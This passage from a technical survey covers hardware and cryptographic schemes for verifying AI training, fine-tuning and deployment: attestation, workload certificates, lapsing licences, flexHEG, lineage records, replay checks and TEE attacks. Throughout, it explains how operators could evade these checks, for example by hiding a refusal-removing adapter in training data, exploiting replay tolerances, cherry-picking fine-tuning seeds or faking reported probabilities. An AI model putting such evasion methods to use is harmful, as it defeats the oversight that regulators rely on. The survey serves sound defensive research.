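An operator who knew when a snapshot was coming could swap in harmless weights just before it. The training history consists of the settings and random seed, the data in the order used, and copies of the weights saved along the way. To protect its secrets, the operator at first hands over only hashes of these files. The two sides then check the real files by re-running parts of the training on a small cluster that both trust (the next section covers how well that works).

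Shavit adds two rules that make a false history harder to construct. The operator must have the chip log a hash of the data and settings before training starts, when the operator cannot yet know which weights the snapshots will record. Every run must also begin with random weights generated from a short seed, so that the operator cannot present one long run as several short ones. The rules fit later stages of training less well. A fine-tune starts from a finished model, so its history has to include that model's history. In reinforcement learning, much of the data cannot be hashed in advance because the model generates it during training.

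Shavit wants people to inspect the chips because an operator with unlimited physical access could probably defeat attestation, but would struggle to do so without leaving damage. The inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. For a run that lasts a year,

inspections a year ≈ ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q × h)

where p is the desired chance of detection, q is the share of the operator's chips in the forbidden part of the run, and h is the chance that a chip took a snapshot during one inspection period. Suppose the limit is 9.9 × 10^24 operations, and an operator with 100,000 H100s uses twice that. The forbidden half would occupy 314 chips for a year at full speed, so q is 0.00314. With a snapshot every ten days on average and an inspection period of 30 days, h is 1 − e⁻³, or about 0.95. For a 90% chance of detection, the inspectors need

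ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00314 × 0.95) ≈ 771 inspections a year

That is less than 1% of the chips. Shavit estimated that monitoring ten million faster chips worldwide for runs of this size would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Smaller runs are much harder to catch. With a limit of 3.14 × 10^23 operations, about what GPT-3 used, the inspectors would have to check 24,300 of the 100,000 chips every year.

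Shavit leaves fine-tuning out of the scheme, and the same arithmetic shows why. If an operator removes a model's safeguards using eight chips for one day, the run produces 0.8 snapshots on average. Inspectors who check 771 of 100,000 chips a year have about a 0.6% chance of finding a snapshot from that run. In a variant of the scheme, each chip signs its hashes and sends them to the verifier's server, so inspectors don't have to pick the right chip. But the eight chips would still have only a 55% chance of taking any snapshot during the run, and the evidence would depend entirely on the chip's firmware and keys.

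The firmware also has to locate the weights in memory, and their location varies with the training code. Shavit suggests logging the compiled code as well, so that someone can work out the location afterwards. It is harder to tell training from the climate models and other scientific work that run on the same chips, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to do so. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt, and an operator could use them to train in secret.

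### A certificate for every job

Baker and colleagues go further and propose a workload certificate for every job. They assume each chip has a form of secure boot that the operator cannot switch off without leaving a trace. The chip then always runs approved system software underneath the operator's programs, and that software handles each job as follows.

1. The operator declares the job when loading it. The declaration gives the type of job, training or inference, and the places in memory or in the data traffic where the weights, training data and users' inputs will be. The code needs no separate declaration, because the operator has to load it anyway.
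2. The system software checks the declaration against the code and against the data that moves through the chips.
3. It tests whether the model, data and code have the properties that the rules require, for example by running a safety test.
4. It signs a certificate and makes sure that the verifier would notice if the operator hid or deleted it.

The system software can run the checks in steps 2 and 3, the verifier can run them inside a TEE, or the chip can sign a log for the verifier to check later.

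An operator might also connect approved chips to others that keep no records. To prevent this, each chip could verify that its neighbours run the approved software before exchanging data with them. The main processor could also list every chip in the certificate, which would reveal any added or missing chips.

Step 2 is the least settled part of the design because the operator may disguise its weights and data. Step 4 is better understood. Baker and colleagues describe four ways to do it, and a verifier could combine them.

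| Route to completeness | How it exposes a missing certificate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secure counter | The chip counts its certificates in storage that can only count upwards. If the count is 500 and the operator shows 499, one is missing. | It counts only jobs that the approved software handled |
| Continuously powered memory | The chip keeps its certificates in memory, with a password that the verifier sent at start-up. A chip that has lost the password may have lost certificates too. | An innocent power cut looks the same as deliberate erasure |
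| Accounting for chip-hours | Each certificate includes the chip time that the job used. The total should match the time for which the operator's chips were running. | Small jobs disappear among idle time and errors |
| Lapsing licences | The chip sends in its certificates, and slows down or stops if no confirmation arrives in time. | Whoever sends the confirmations can shut the operator down |

Accounting for chip-hours is well suited to finding a large secret training run, but less suited to finding a small fine-tune. A fine-tune on eight chips for one day takes only 192 chip-hours, or one part in 37,500 of what 10,000 chips provide in 30 days. The verifier also needs to know how many chips the operator has and how long they ran, which may require measurements from outside the chips.

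The counter and the licences depend much less on the size of the job, so they are more promising for fine-tunes. However, Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to work that uses thousands of chips for months. Covering every small fine-tune would extend oversight to much ordinary research.

A job run without the approved software might leave no certificate, so Baker and colleagues suggest ways to show that the software never stopped running. The chip maker could issue an update that removes the option to switch off secure boot. The chip could have a separate counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. The verifier could also query chips at random times and require an answer before the operator has time to restore the approved version.

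### Licences that lapse

The licence does most to change the operator's incentives, because it stops a chip from working instead of only exposing a violation afterwards. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one version, a temporary password that unlocks a set number of operations or memory transfers. When the chip has used them up, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator gets a new licence. Petrie and colleagues argue that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off-switch, because an owner could block a shutdown signal.

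*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that chip makers could use a firmware update to add basic licensing within a year to chips that verify their firmware, refuse older versions and have secure permanent memory. Attackers might defeat the licensing, but doing so reliably on thousands of chips could be difficult. A licence alone does not show what the chip did, so the verifier has to make each renewal depend on the certificates.

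The verifier need not have the power to refuse licences. In one variant from Baker and colleagues, a few of the operator's own chips issue the licences while the verifier monitors all communication with them. The verifier then learns of every licensed chip but cannot shut any down. A state would probably find this easier to accept than an off-switch under foreign control, although the state would have to protect the issuing chips from sabotage.

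### A separate processor on the data path

In the designs described so far, the accelerator or its host computer produces the evidence about its own work. Both are fast, complicated products that outsiders cannot easily inspect. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, gives the task to a separate guarantee processor, which can be slower, simpler and open to public scrutiny. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) sketched an early version, in which instructions pass through an "interlock" before reaching the accelerator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) developed the idea in detail. A protective housing keeps the operator from bypassing the processor.

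Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising place for the processor. The card carries data between servers, and companies other than the accelerator's maker can produce it. It can also read the accelerator's memory, but that data passes through several components on the way, and a skilled attacker might falsify it. This matters especially for fine-tunes, because a job that fits on one server sends little over the network, so the processor would have to rely on those memory reads.

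To find out what the accelerator is doing, the processor could have the operator's software declare each operation as it happens, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers, and then recompute a random sample. Petrie and Aarne would like a processor that can keep up with one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell GPU, which would let it recheck about 0.5% of the work. If it picked operations at random and saw the true data, an operator who falsified 1,000 of them would escape with a probability of

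(1 − 1/192)^1000 ≈ 0.5%

At 10 kilobytes a second for each accelerator, a cluster of 100,000 produces a gigabyte of records every second, so the processors would have to analyse the records in parallel. No one has yet shown that they can do this for a modern training run.

The processors also control which chips can work together. They form an encrypted cluster in seven steps:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which.
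2. Each guarantee processor works out which devices it will send to.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from an outside authority that approves the connections or from a table it already holds.
4. It creates a random session key and uses it to encrypt its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients recover the session key, and can check that the sender has approval.
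7. They load the session key into their decryption hardware and start to receive data.

A chip outside the declared cluster could not read any data it received. If an outside authority supplies the keys in step 3, that authority also learns how many chips are about to work together. Each sender uses the same session key for all its recipients, so an attacker who breaks into one device could impersonate every sender whose key that device holds.

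Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost from the amount of data that an H100 exchanges. At about 75 operations per byte, encrypting its traffic with other GPUs over NVLink would take

900 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3%

of the chip's computing power. Traffic to the wider network would take about 0.5%, and traffic to the chip's own memory about 11%. Dedicated encryption hardware would handle this load, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the hardware.

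Once the connections are secure, the processors can pass records along with the data. Each processor keeps a count of the operations its own accelerator has performed, plus the highest count it has received for each other accelerator. It sends the whole list with any data. The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. Separate entries give A the correct total of 3,000, whereas with one running total A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

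An operator could reset the count by bringing in a half-trained model disguised as new training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor examine outside data or delaying its use. If every run has to stop at 10^26 operations and outside data is held for three months, an operator who wants to reach 10^27 by repeated restarts needs at least 30 months. This would seriously hinder a large secret run, but counting operations is not much use against fine-tuning, because fine-tuning adds so few.

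### Rules that can change

The "flexible" in flexHEG refers to the rules, which the parties can change after the chips are in use. A processor accepts an update only if enough named parties sign it, such as five out of seven governments. Minor changes might need fewer signatures than major ones, and an update can also change who must sign later updates.

To stop operators from ignoring updates, each licence can specify the oldest version of the rules that is still valid. A processor with an older version then blocks the accelerator. If licences last three months, an operator can put off a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but give operators more work, especially at sites with no internet connection.

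Petrie and Aarne also consider preventing later updates from removing the basic uses allowed without a licence. They warn that nobody could then fix a security flaw in these fallback rules without the operators' cooperation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no prototype exists for requiring several signatories to approve a training run, and the open questions include what should happen when one does not respond.

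### Four ways to build it

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions to accelerators.

| Version | Where the checks run | Time needed | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | On the accelerator's chip or circuit board | 3.7 to 7.9 years | An attacker cannot easily alter signals inside the chip | Needs the chip maker's help and does nothing for existing chips |
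| Retrofitted | On an added or replaced part, such as the network card | 2 to 4 years if integration goes smoothly | Works with existing accelerators | An attacker can more easily disconnect it or feed it false data |
| Firmware | On processors already in the accelerator | 2 to 4 years, or less for basic licensing | Needs no new parts and can have direct access to the chip's state | Outsiders cannot easily inspect it, and a well-timed voltage pulse can defeat some signature checks |
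| Software | In a TEE on the main processor | Shortest | Lets developers build and test the checks now | Records what ran but cannot stop the operator from running something else |

The figure for the integrated version is the sum of the one to four years needed to change the leading designs and the 2.7 to 3.9 years needed for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier AI. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for large new data centres. Even if chip makers had begun in April 2025, when Petrie and Aarne wrote, the integrated version would not have displaced older chips before about the end of 2028. An agreement reached before then would have to rely on retrofits, firmware or software.

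Petrie and Aarne think software may be secure enough for regulation within one country, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. They do not expect it to withstand a sophisticated attacker with unrestricted physical access, so they see it as a stopgap for agreements between states. Verifiers could also check an operator's records against evidence gathered outside its chips, such as the network data that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes to collect.

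### One fine-tune from parent to permit

A lineage record combines these pieces. Petrie and colleagues describe signed "receipts" for training, testing and use, each of which identifies a job's input data and output. If a developer fine-tunes an approved model, P, on customer-service conversations to produce a new model, F, the record could have four links.

| Link | What the signed record contains | Where judgement enters |
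|---|---|---|
| Approved parent | The hash of P and the tests it passed | Whether P is safe enough to build on |
| Fine-tuning job | The hashes of P, the training data, the code and F, with the settings, the random seed and the job's number | Which data and training methods to allow |
| Safety test | The hashes of F and the test, with the result | Which tests to use and what counts as a pass |
| Deployment permit | The hashes of F, its standing instructions and its serving code, with a list of permitted chips and an expiry date | Whether the results justify the intended use |

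The regulator signs the approval and the permit, and the chips sign the records of the fine-tuning job and the test. Before a chip loads F, its guarantee processor checks the signatures and the expiry date. It also checks that the job started from the same P that the regulator approved, and that F has the same hash in the last three links (the fine-tuning record, the test record and the permit). If the developer then rounds F to lower precision, the chip that does the rounding has to add another link.

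The processor can do this matching automatically, but people have to make the judgements. In the original plan for flexHEG, the chips would have checked every rule themselves, without the authorities knowing where the chips were or what they were doing. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, partly because a chip cannot observe malicious intent. In practice, the developer would have to either share some information about F with the regulator or let the regulator's staff or an AI auditor examine the data under supervision.

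Suppose the developer secretly wants a version without refusals. If it trains P on harmful examples and declares them honestly, the record will be accurate, and detection will depend on someone reading the data or on the safety test. If it runs the job but withholds the certificate, the job numbers will have a gap. The model will also lack a permit, so a chip that enforces the rules would not run it. On chips that only keep records, the developer could still use the model until the verifier noticed the gap.

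The developer could also copy P's unencrypted weights off the monitored chips, and anyone who has them could then fine-tune them on ordinary hardware without creating a record. A flexHEG device could prevent this by encrypting the weights so that only other approved devices can decrypt them, but as with key release, the protection has to start when the developer first trains P. For an openly published model, a lineage record can show where an approved version came from, but it can't prevent people from making unrecorded versions.

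### Disguised weights and data

The fine-tuning link is the weakest because it assumes that the system software can recognise the real weights and data. A verifier cannot assume that a training job's inputs are the training data or that its outputs are the trained model. Baker and colleagues point out that an operator could encode forbidden weights in a harmless-looking output. The chips could also generate training data themselves instead of receiving it from outside.

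Small adapters make this easier. The adapter for the 7-billion-weight model in the earlier example is about 8 MB. An operator could train one elsewhere and hide it in a 10 GB file of customer conversations, where it would make up less than 0.1% of the data. A few lines of code could then extract the adapter and add it to the approved weights. The certificate would contain the correct hashes of the parent and the file but describe the adapter as conversations.

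Baker and colleagues suggest requiring training code to have a fixed structure, which in simplified form is

gradient = slope of the model's error on the declared data, at its current weights

new weights = old weights + an update calculated from the gradients so far

The update rule would also have to be short, for instance under 10,000 characters of Python. Code in this form cannot replace the weights with a finished set hidden in the data. The operator could still hide something in the part that runs the model and calculates its error, but reviewers would have much less code to examine closely. The formula applies only to training, so the verifier would need other checks to catch an operator who declares an inference job and adds the adapter there.

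The verifier can also examine the data by comparing its word frequencies with those of ordinary text, tracing a sample back to public sources, or having an AI model check the files for anything odd. An operator can prepare for each of these checks. For example, it could spread the hidden numbers thinly through normal-looking text, or publish a dataset that already contains them and cite it as the source.

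Nobody has a reliable method for finding the real weights and data when the operator is trying to hide them, even with trustworthy system software that can see the running code and the memory. Baker and colleagues list this among the main unsolved problems for certificates. They suggest storing the code and data securely so that the verifier can re-examine them when its methods improve. This might deter an operator who would benefit from a violation only after years, but not one who needs an unsafe model for only a few weeks.

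## Prototypes that certify a test result or re-run declared work

Certifying every job on every chip is still a plan, but researchers have built working prototypes for two parts of the lineage record, the safety test and the fine-tuning job. Some run the work on trusted hardware, which signs a record of it. Others let the operator use ordinary hardware, and a verifier repeats part of the work later. Nearly all published tests of these prototypes use small models.

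### A signed test score

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that tests a model without showing the weights to the auditor or the test questions to the developer.

1. If the model needs to be smaller, a TEE rounds it to lower precision and signs a statement containing the hashes of the full and rounded versions.
2. A fresh TEE starts from published software, creates a key pair and publishes an attestation report that includes the public key.
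3. The developer checks the report and sends the model, encrypted for that TEE. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
4. The TEE runs the test in a sealed-off compartment, so that malicious code in the model or the test cannot interfere with the measurements.
5. It hashes the model and the test, signs a statement that ties both hashes to a single overall score, and publishes the statement in a public log.
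6. When someone later uses the model, another TEE checks the model's hash against the log. It returns each answer with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE without a GPU, so Schnabl and colleagues used the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, each rounded to 4 bits. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three standard tests: one with multiple-choice questions, one that asks for summaries, and ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages, some meant to provoke toxic answers.

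| | Inside the TEE | Same number of processor cores, no TEE | L40S GPU, no TEE, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The TEE itself reduced the speed by only about 10%, but it doubled the cost because it required renting a larger machine. At the prices in the table, a test inside the TEE costs about 48 times as much as one on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their figure is for an ordinary processor without the TEE. Producing 500 answers of 256 tokens, the longest the toxicity test allowed, would take about 19 hours inside the TEE, compared with 11 minutes on the GPU.

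Most of this overhead should disappear on a GPU that has its own TEE. Schnabl and colleagues expected the overhead to fall to as little as five times, and later measurements by Asad and Grunseid suggest that a few per cent is realistic for well-configured software.

### What a true score is worth

The signature shows that published software ran a particular test on a particular model and got a particular score, but not that the test was any good. In the toxicity test, for example, Schnabl and colleagues report that 1.78% of the ToxicChat prompts are jailbreak attempts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards. That is about nine prompts out of 500, far too few to show how well the safeguards hold up. The sample is also small for measuring ordinary toxicity, because the 2.4% rate represents 12 answers and is compatible with a true rate between about 1.2% and 4.2%.

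If the questions are secret, the public sees only their hash and has to trust the regulator who approved the test. The system also does not guarantee that every test result is published. A developer who controls the host could switch the machine off before it publishes a bad score, and Schnabl and colleagues treat attacks that only block the service as out of scope. A regulator would therefore need to know how many tests were started.

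Another gap is that the system lets a developer serve the full model based on the rounded model's score, even though the two may behave differently. The signed statement shows only that the rounded model came from the full one. In the experiment, the 4-bit model's accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower than the 16-bit model's, although a difference in context size may explain part of this.

Users of the prototype also have to trust Amazon, which both makes the TEE and runs the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several makers' TEEs so that each reader can choose which result to believe. The developer might well refuse, because breaking any one of the TEEs would be enough to leak its weights.

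### Signing a fine-tuning run

A signed test is more useful if the verifier also knows how the developer made the model. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents AICert, an early attempt by the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security to give verifiers this information. AICert uses a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM) that the cloud company provides. A TPM is a security component, found in most servers, that holds the measured-boot registers and signs their contents.

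According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, AICert starts a virtual machine and measures its software as it boots. It then hashes the inputs into one register, runs the fine-tuning, and hashes the resulting weights into another. The cloud company signs the contents of all the registers. Anyone who has the training inputs can check them against the signed hashes, as Millet explains in *AICert v1.0*.

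AICert has so far been of little use to regulators. In 2024 it covered only fine-tuning on publicly available data on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no outsider had audited it. Support for GPUs in confidential mode was still to come, so users had to trust the cloud company not to interfere. Mithril Security itself says that AICert can certify only that a specific piece of code ran on some data. This is more accurate than Aguirre and Millet's claim that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, since they acknowledge that the project had not addressed how to detect poisoned data.

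*AIBoMGen* (2026) moves training to a neutral platform, which records and signs the data, base model, settings, software and results of every job. This would suit a small company that already trains on a rented platform, but a leading developer is unlikely to move its training to somebody else's.

A more complete system, *PAL\*M*, puts both the main processor and the GPU inside the protected area, using Intel's TDX and an NVIDIA H100. Its designers had to deal with datasets too large for the TEE's memory. These stay on a disk that the host controls, so, as with Tinfoil's weights files, a single check before loading is not enough. Training also reads the records in random order, and an ordinary hash depends on the order. *PAL\*M* therefore hashes each record at the moment of use and combines the results in a way that ignores order, roughly

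dataset measurement = h(record 1) + h(record 2) + h(record 3) + …

where h is a hash function and the addition is of a special kind that makes forgery hard. The measurement comes out the same however the training program shuffles the data, but a swapped record changes it.

*PAL\*M* can attest fine-tuning, rounding, tests and chat sessions, which covers most of the links in a lineage record. It adds less than 11% to the running time of common operations, which is good evidence that existing hardware can produce the records with tolerable overhead. Its designers also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for flaws in security protocols. Its attestations still depend on nobody physically tampering with the hardware, for example by swapping the GPU.

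*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) objects that TEEs alone cannot settle disputes about which data a developer used or whether the training followed the rules. It proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement without revealing the underlying data. *PAL\*M*'s record-by-record hashing answers much of the objection about data, if the hardware is sound. Proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware, but they are very slow. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculate that, for one such system, a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to check.

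### Joining signed steps into a graph

A model usually goes through many steps on different machines, and an auditor needs to know that the signed steps fit together. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for checking this in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each organisation trains the model on its own data and sends its update to a central party, which averages the updates and sends back a new model.

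VerifiableFL signs a separate record for each step, with hashes of its inputs, code and outputs. The auditor's program links two records when an output of one has the same hash as an input of the other. If someone alters an update on its way to the central party, the hashes differ and the link is missing. If an organisation skips a required step, such as removing personal information, the graph of linked records has the wrong shape. If it changes its dataset partway through training, a new hash appears in the later rounds.

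VerifiableFL also reduces what the hardware has to keep secret. Side channels have leaked keys from TEEs, so Guo and colleagues use what they call an exclave, which protects code and data from being altered but not from being read. The only secret is the signing key, which a separate security processor holds. This suits oversight fairly well, because an operator who owns the model and the data already knows what is in the machine's memory, and the verifier mostly needs assurance that nobody changed it. Secret test questions would be an exception.

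An exclave needs changes to AMD's firmware that Guo and colleagues could not make, so they imitated it with a virtual TPM, which gives slightly weaker security. They also assume that nobody physically extracts the key. In tests with six models, the largest of which was GPT-2 with 124 million weights on four H100s, the system slowed training by less than 12%. Signing a record took about 4 milliseconds, and hashing took 687 milliseconds per gigabyte. At that speed, hashing a 140 GB model would take about 96 seconds, which is acceptable once per job but far too slow after every training step. Auditing 100 organisations over 1,000 rounds took only 19 seconds and needed 162 MB of records.

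Guo and colleagues note that a record proves that at least one run of the code turned those inputs into those outputs, but doesn't rule out other runs. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the same model 50 times on harmless data, with different random seeds, and keeps the version that happens to have lost the most refusals. Every record for that version will be true, and its graph will have no gaps. But the auditor will not see the other 49 versions, or a model that the developer trained separately and never declared.

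### Re-running part of the training

The alternative is to let the operator train on ordinary hardware and then check the work by repeating parts of it, as in Shavit's scheme. Researchers proposed this method, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. The verifier loads one of the operator's checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), repeats the training up to the next checkpoint and compares the results. Proof-of-training-data followed in 2023 and focuses on whether the dataset the developer hands over is the one it used. The developer gives the verifier the data, code and checkpoints, and has to trust the verifier to keep them secret.

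For small fine-tunes, saving checkpoints is easy. A run of 5,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100 steps has 50 checkpoints. For the 8 MB adapter in the earlier example they would take up 400 MB, while copies of the whole 14 GB model would take up 700 GB. (The optimiser, which calculates the updates, keeps numbers of its own that a replay also needs, so the real totals are higher.)

It is harder to decide whether the results match. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, for instance,

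(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

A GPU may change the order of arithmetic operations depending on its type, its software and what else it is processing. Two honest runs can therefore end with slightly different weights, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance.

A dishonest operator can exploit the tolerance. Suppose the verifier accepts a difference of 0.01% in a weight over each stretch of training that it repeats. An operator who pushes the weight in the same direction in each of 1,000 stretches could move it by about 10%, and every stretch would pass. Repeating the whole run one stretch at a time would not catch this. Guo and colleagues conclude that existing forms of proof-of-learning are either far too slow or open to this sort of subversion, and Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to defeat a partial re-run as an open research problem.

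*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to cloud fine-tuning for a client who supplies the data but cannot see the weights. Its system, AFTUNE, divides a run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers of the model for a few training steps.

1. As the training runs at full speed on ordinary GPUs, the provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the client.
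2. After the run, the client picks blocks at random. The provider does not know in advance which ones.
3. A TEE on the provider's main processor loads the saved numbers for those blocks, checks them against the hashes and repeats the calculation.
4. If the results agree within a tolerance, the block passes. The client never receives the weights.

Since each block is small, the TEE never has to hold the whole model. The method would also work with accelerators that have no security features. Jin and colleagues tried it on real TEE hardware and report modest overhead for both adapters and full fine-tuning.

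Random checks are much better at catching widespread cheating than a single false block. If a share f of the blocks is false and the client checks k of them,

chance of catching at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^k

If each block covers four layers and three steps, a 3,000-step run of a 32-layer model has 8 × 1,000 = 8,000 blocks, and a client who checks 1% of them repeats 80. If the provider falsified a tenth of the blocks, the client would almost certainly notice. The chance of detection falls to 55% if 1% of the blocks are false, and to 1% if only one is. A provider that wants to save money has to cheat throughout the run, so it would probably be caught. But a developer who wants to weaken a model's safeguards may need only a brief intervention, because as few as ten harmful examples have been enough in some experiments.

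Removing the numerical differences would remove the need for a tolerance. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, the auditor retrains the whole model with a method that controls numerical differences between its GPU and the trainer's. Both sides store their weights in a hash tree. If they disagree about the result, they compare the halfway point, then the halfway point of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. For 5,000 steps, this finds the disputed step in at most 13 comparisons. However, the auditor needs as much computing power as the trainer. That is affordable for fine-tunes like Egler and colleagues', which cost $120 on average, but hardly for the original training of a leading model.

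### Checking which model wrote an answer

Replay can also show whether an answer came from the declared weights. The verifier runs the approved model over the prompt and the finished answer and checks whether the answer is consistent with what that model would produce. This is faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one by one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times.

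In TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, the operator saves a fingerprint of the model's activations as the model generates text. For every 32 tokens, the operator takes the 128 largest activations in the last layer, the values that rounding affects least, and packs them into 258 bytes. Saving all the activations would take 262 KB. The verifier recomputes the values and rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 differ in size by roughly a factor of two or more, or if the rest differ by more than a small amount.

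In tests on three models, honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 such mismatches. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and swapping in a different model produced at least 125. TOPLOC made no errors, which is less impressive because Ong and colleagues chose the limits after seeing these results, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide.

A more serious weakness is that the fingerprint shows the declared model can process the text, not that it wrote it. An operator could write the answer with a different model, then run the declared one over it to get a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the cheat must still run the correct model. That should deter a company that swaps models to save money, but an operator hiding a model without refusals would gladly do the extra run.

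Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words as well. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random numbers to the scores so that answers vary. If the verifier knows the seed that generated the random numbers, it can repeat the choice:

total for a token = model's score + temperature × random number

gap = highest total in the verifier's re-run − total for the token that the operator reported

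A gap of zero means both sides chose the same token. With honest operators this happened more than 98% of the time, and the gap was usually small in the remaining cases. An answer from a very different model would contain many tokens the declared model would not have chosen with that seed.

Token-DiFR detected a model rounded to 4 bits almost perfectly from 300 tokens, with an AUROC above 0.999. Detecting subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model with 30 billion weights, the method missed the two smallest changes, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 and a bug that affected 1% of tokens, when the honest runs came from different kinds of GPU. It detected both when the verifier's hardware and software matched the operator's.

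Spot checks can use a temperature of zero, which removes the randomness and the need for a shared seed. But a dishonest operator could then use the approved model only for requests at that temperature, so the verifier has to check ordinary traffic, with seeds. The verifier also needs the weights to replay requests, so for a private model the replay would have to run inside a TEE or on a cluster that both sides trust.

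### Whether a light fine-tune shows up

Most of these tests simulate a company that cuts costs by serving a cheaper model. A regulator is more interested in a light fine-tune that removes refusals but leaves most answers unchanged, and there is little evidence on whether these tests can detect one. Ong and colleagues say that slight updates from fine-tuning are significantly harder to detect and leave them to future research. Karvonen and colleagues' main experiments do not include a fine-tune.

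Two newer methods have done well against larger swaps. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tested seven cases in which a provider claims to serve one model and serves another. Its method caught more than 99.8% of the swaps, with false-alarm rates of 0.6% on programming prompts and 1.2% on general ones. The result does not cover a provider that adapts to the check. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) tested an adaptive attacker, who trained an adapter to make a smaller model imitate the declared one's internal features. The attacker could see all 96 of the verifier's probes, but the best imitation still scored 2.78 times the alarm threshold. A fine-tune of the declared model may be harder to detect, because it starts much closer to that model than a smaller model does.

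*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that small changes to a model leave a trace. Some services report the probability that the model gave to each token. The method repeatedly requests a single token and tests whether its average probability has shifted. This detected one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Like a hash, the test can show that the model changed but not whether the change was harmful. It also relies on the service to report its real probabilities, and an operator under suspicion could report those of the old model instead.

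| Method | What the verifier needs | Small changes it detected | Light fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC (Ong and colleagues) | The weights and a fingerprint of about 8 bytes per token | A short hidden instruction | Left to future research |
| Token-DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues) | The weights and the random seed | A temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, on matching hardware | Not in the main experiments |
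| Probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues) | A service that reports token probabilities | One step of fine-tuning | Detected, if the reported probabilities are real |

Exact replay would be the surest way to detect a light fine-tune, but numerical noise makes it difficult. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with no randomness in the choice of words, and gave 80 different answers. The researchers who ran that test also showed that software with a fixed order of calculation can remove much of the noise on a given type of hardware. The verifier can then demand identical numbers, and even a tiny change to the weights would normally alter some of them. The operator would have to accept the prescribed software and hardware and submit its answers for checking, and someone using an unsafe model in private would leave those answers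 out.

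## What published security failures mean when the operator owns the machine

Nearly all the products and prototypes described so far depend on a chip keeping its signing key secret from whoever holds the chip. In October 2025, researchers disclosed an attack, TEE.fail, that lets the owner of a current server extract such a key with equipment costing less than $1,000. AMD and Intel answered that they had never promised their products would prevent it.

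### What the chip makers promise

AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), a notice dated 28 October, that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of its SEV-SNP technology. Intel published its own notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), the same day and did not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope.

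The promised protection is mainly against attackers who control the machine's software. According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), memory encryption also covers passive physical attacks, such as reading memory chips after the machine is switched off, but not active tampering with the hardware.

A cloud customer can accept that because, as Rezabek and colleagues argue, a cloud company would lose more in reputation and future revenue by attacking its own machines than it could gain. A verifier can't rely on this argument when the people who guard the building work for the operator being verified. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) rejects the makers' position altogether, arguing that TEEs should withstand physical access because they are meant to separate the company that runs a chip from the one that secures it. Verifiers need that protection,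 but the makers don't offer it.

Intel's technical paper on memory protection (2026) states the limits of what the company promises. The stronger mode in the table stores a short check value with each block of memory, and only some processors support it.

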